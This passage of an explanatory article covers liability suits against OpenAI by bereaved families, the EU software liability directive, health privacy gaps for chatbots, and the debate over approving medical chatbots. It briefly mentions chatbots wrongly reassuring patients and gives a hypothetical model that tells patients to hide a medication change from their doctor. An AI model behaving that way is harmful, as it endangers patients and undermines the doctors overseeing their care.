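The families instead rely mainly on older law. To prove negligence, they must show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. For product liability, they can argue that ChatGPT had a defective design or lacked adequate warnings. It is still unclear how far courts will treat a chatbot's words as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, to go ahead, but the parties settled before trial. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI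 Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in San Francisco now finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

A new EU directive explicitly counts software as a product, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will still have to prove a defect and a causal link, but courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence and, in some complex cases, will be able to presume the link.

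### Who protects an uploaded test result?

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers most health care providers, health insurers and companies that handle data for them. It protects a blood test result in a hospital's records. If the patient downloads the result and uploads it to a consumer chatbot, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but not the chatbot company's. If hospital staff entered the same result into a product such as ChatGPT for Healthcare, under a suitable contract, HIPAA would apply.

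Consumer law covers part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. Its breach notification rule also requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users if someone obtains their data, or the app shares it, without their permission. The rule covers electronic health records that the individual controls and that can draw on several sources, so it applies more clearly to a chatbot connected to a patient's medical records than to one that receives a single pasted result. Some states go further. Washington, for example, generally requires consent before a company collects or shares health data beyond what it needs to provide the service, and lets people sue.

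A company's promises matter more when no specific health law applies. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026. They allege that outside contractors review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI therefore misled them. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. The issue affects many patients because uploading medical information to chatbots is common.

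Health data has stronger protection in the EU and the UK, where a company needs a specific legal ground, often explicit consent, to process it. People can ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, for its deletion. These rights apply to general chatbots too, whether or not they are medical devices.

### Stricter approval or wider access?

People who want stricter approval can point out that a drug company couldn't sell a pill to millions of people and wait for lawsuits to reveal its side effects. Chatbots now interpret test results and suggest treatments, so a disclaimer may not describe how people use them. A regulator that required studies with users before launch could also have found the problems that appeared in the British trial.

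Approval has practical problems, however. Companies change their models every few months, and a version could be obsolete before its trial ended. The FDA can approve some future changes to a device in advance, but specifying everything that might change in a general chatbot is difficult. A company could also avoid the process by making its product refuse health questions, and some users would then turn to less careful products.

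The case for wider access is strongest where people would otherwise get no advice. A mother who lives hours from a clinic may benefit from a chatbot that recognises dehydration in her baby, even if it is less accurate than a doctor. Expensive approval could also discourage companies from offering chatbots in poor countries or in languages with few speakers.

But a shortage of doctors also makes some chatbot errors more harmful. If a chatbot sends too many people with minor illnesses to the only clinic in a district, seriously ill patients wait longer. If it wrongly reassures someone, there may be no later appointment for a doctor to correct the mistake. Most tests of triage advice come from rich countries, so they can't show whether the benefits outweigh these risks elsewhere.

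Regulators could require companies to report serious injuries without first making every chatbot pass a clinical trial. Companies would need a way to receive reports from users and doctors, and an independent body would need access to the relevant conversations, with the patient's consent where possible. The reports would miss many injuries and wouldn't count the harms that chatbots prevent. But they could reveal a repeated fault, such as a model that tells patients to hide a change of medication from their doctor, before several families discover it separately.
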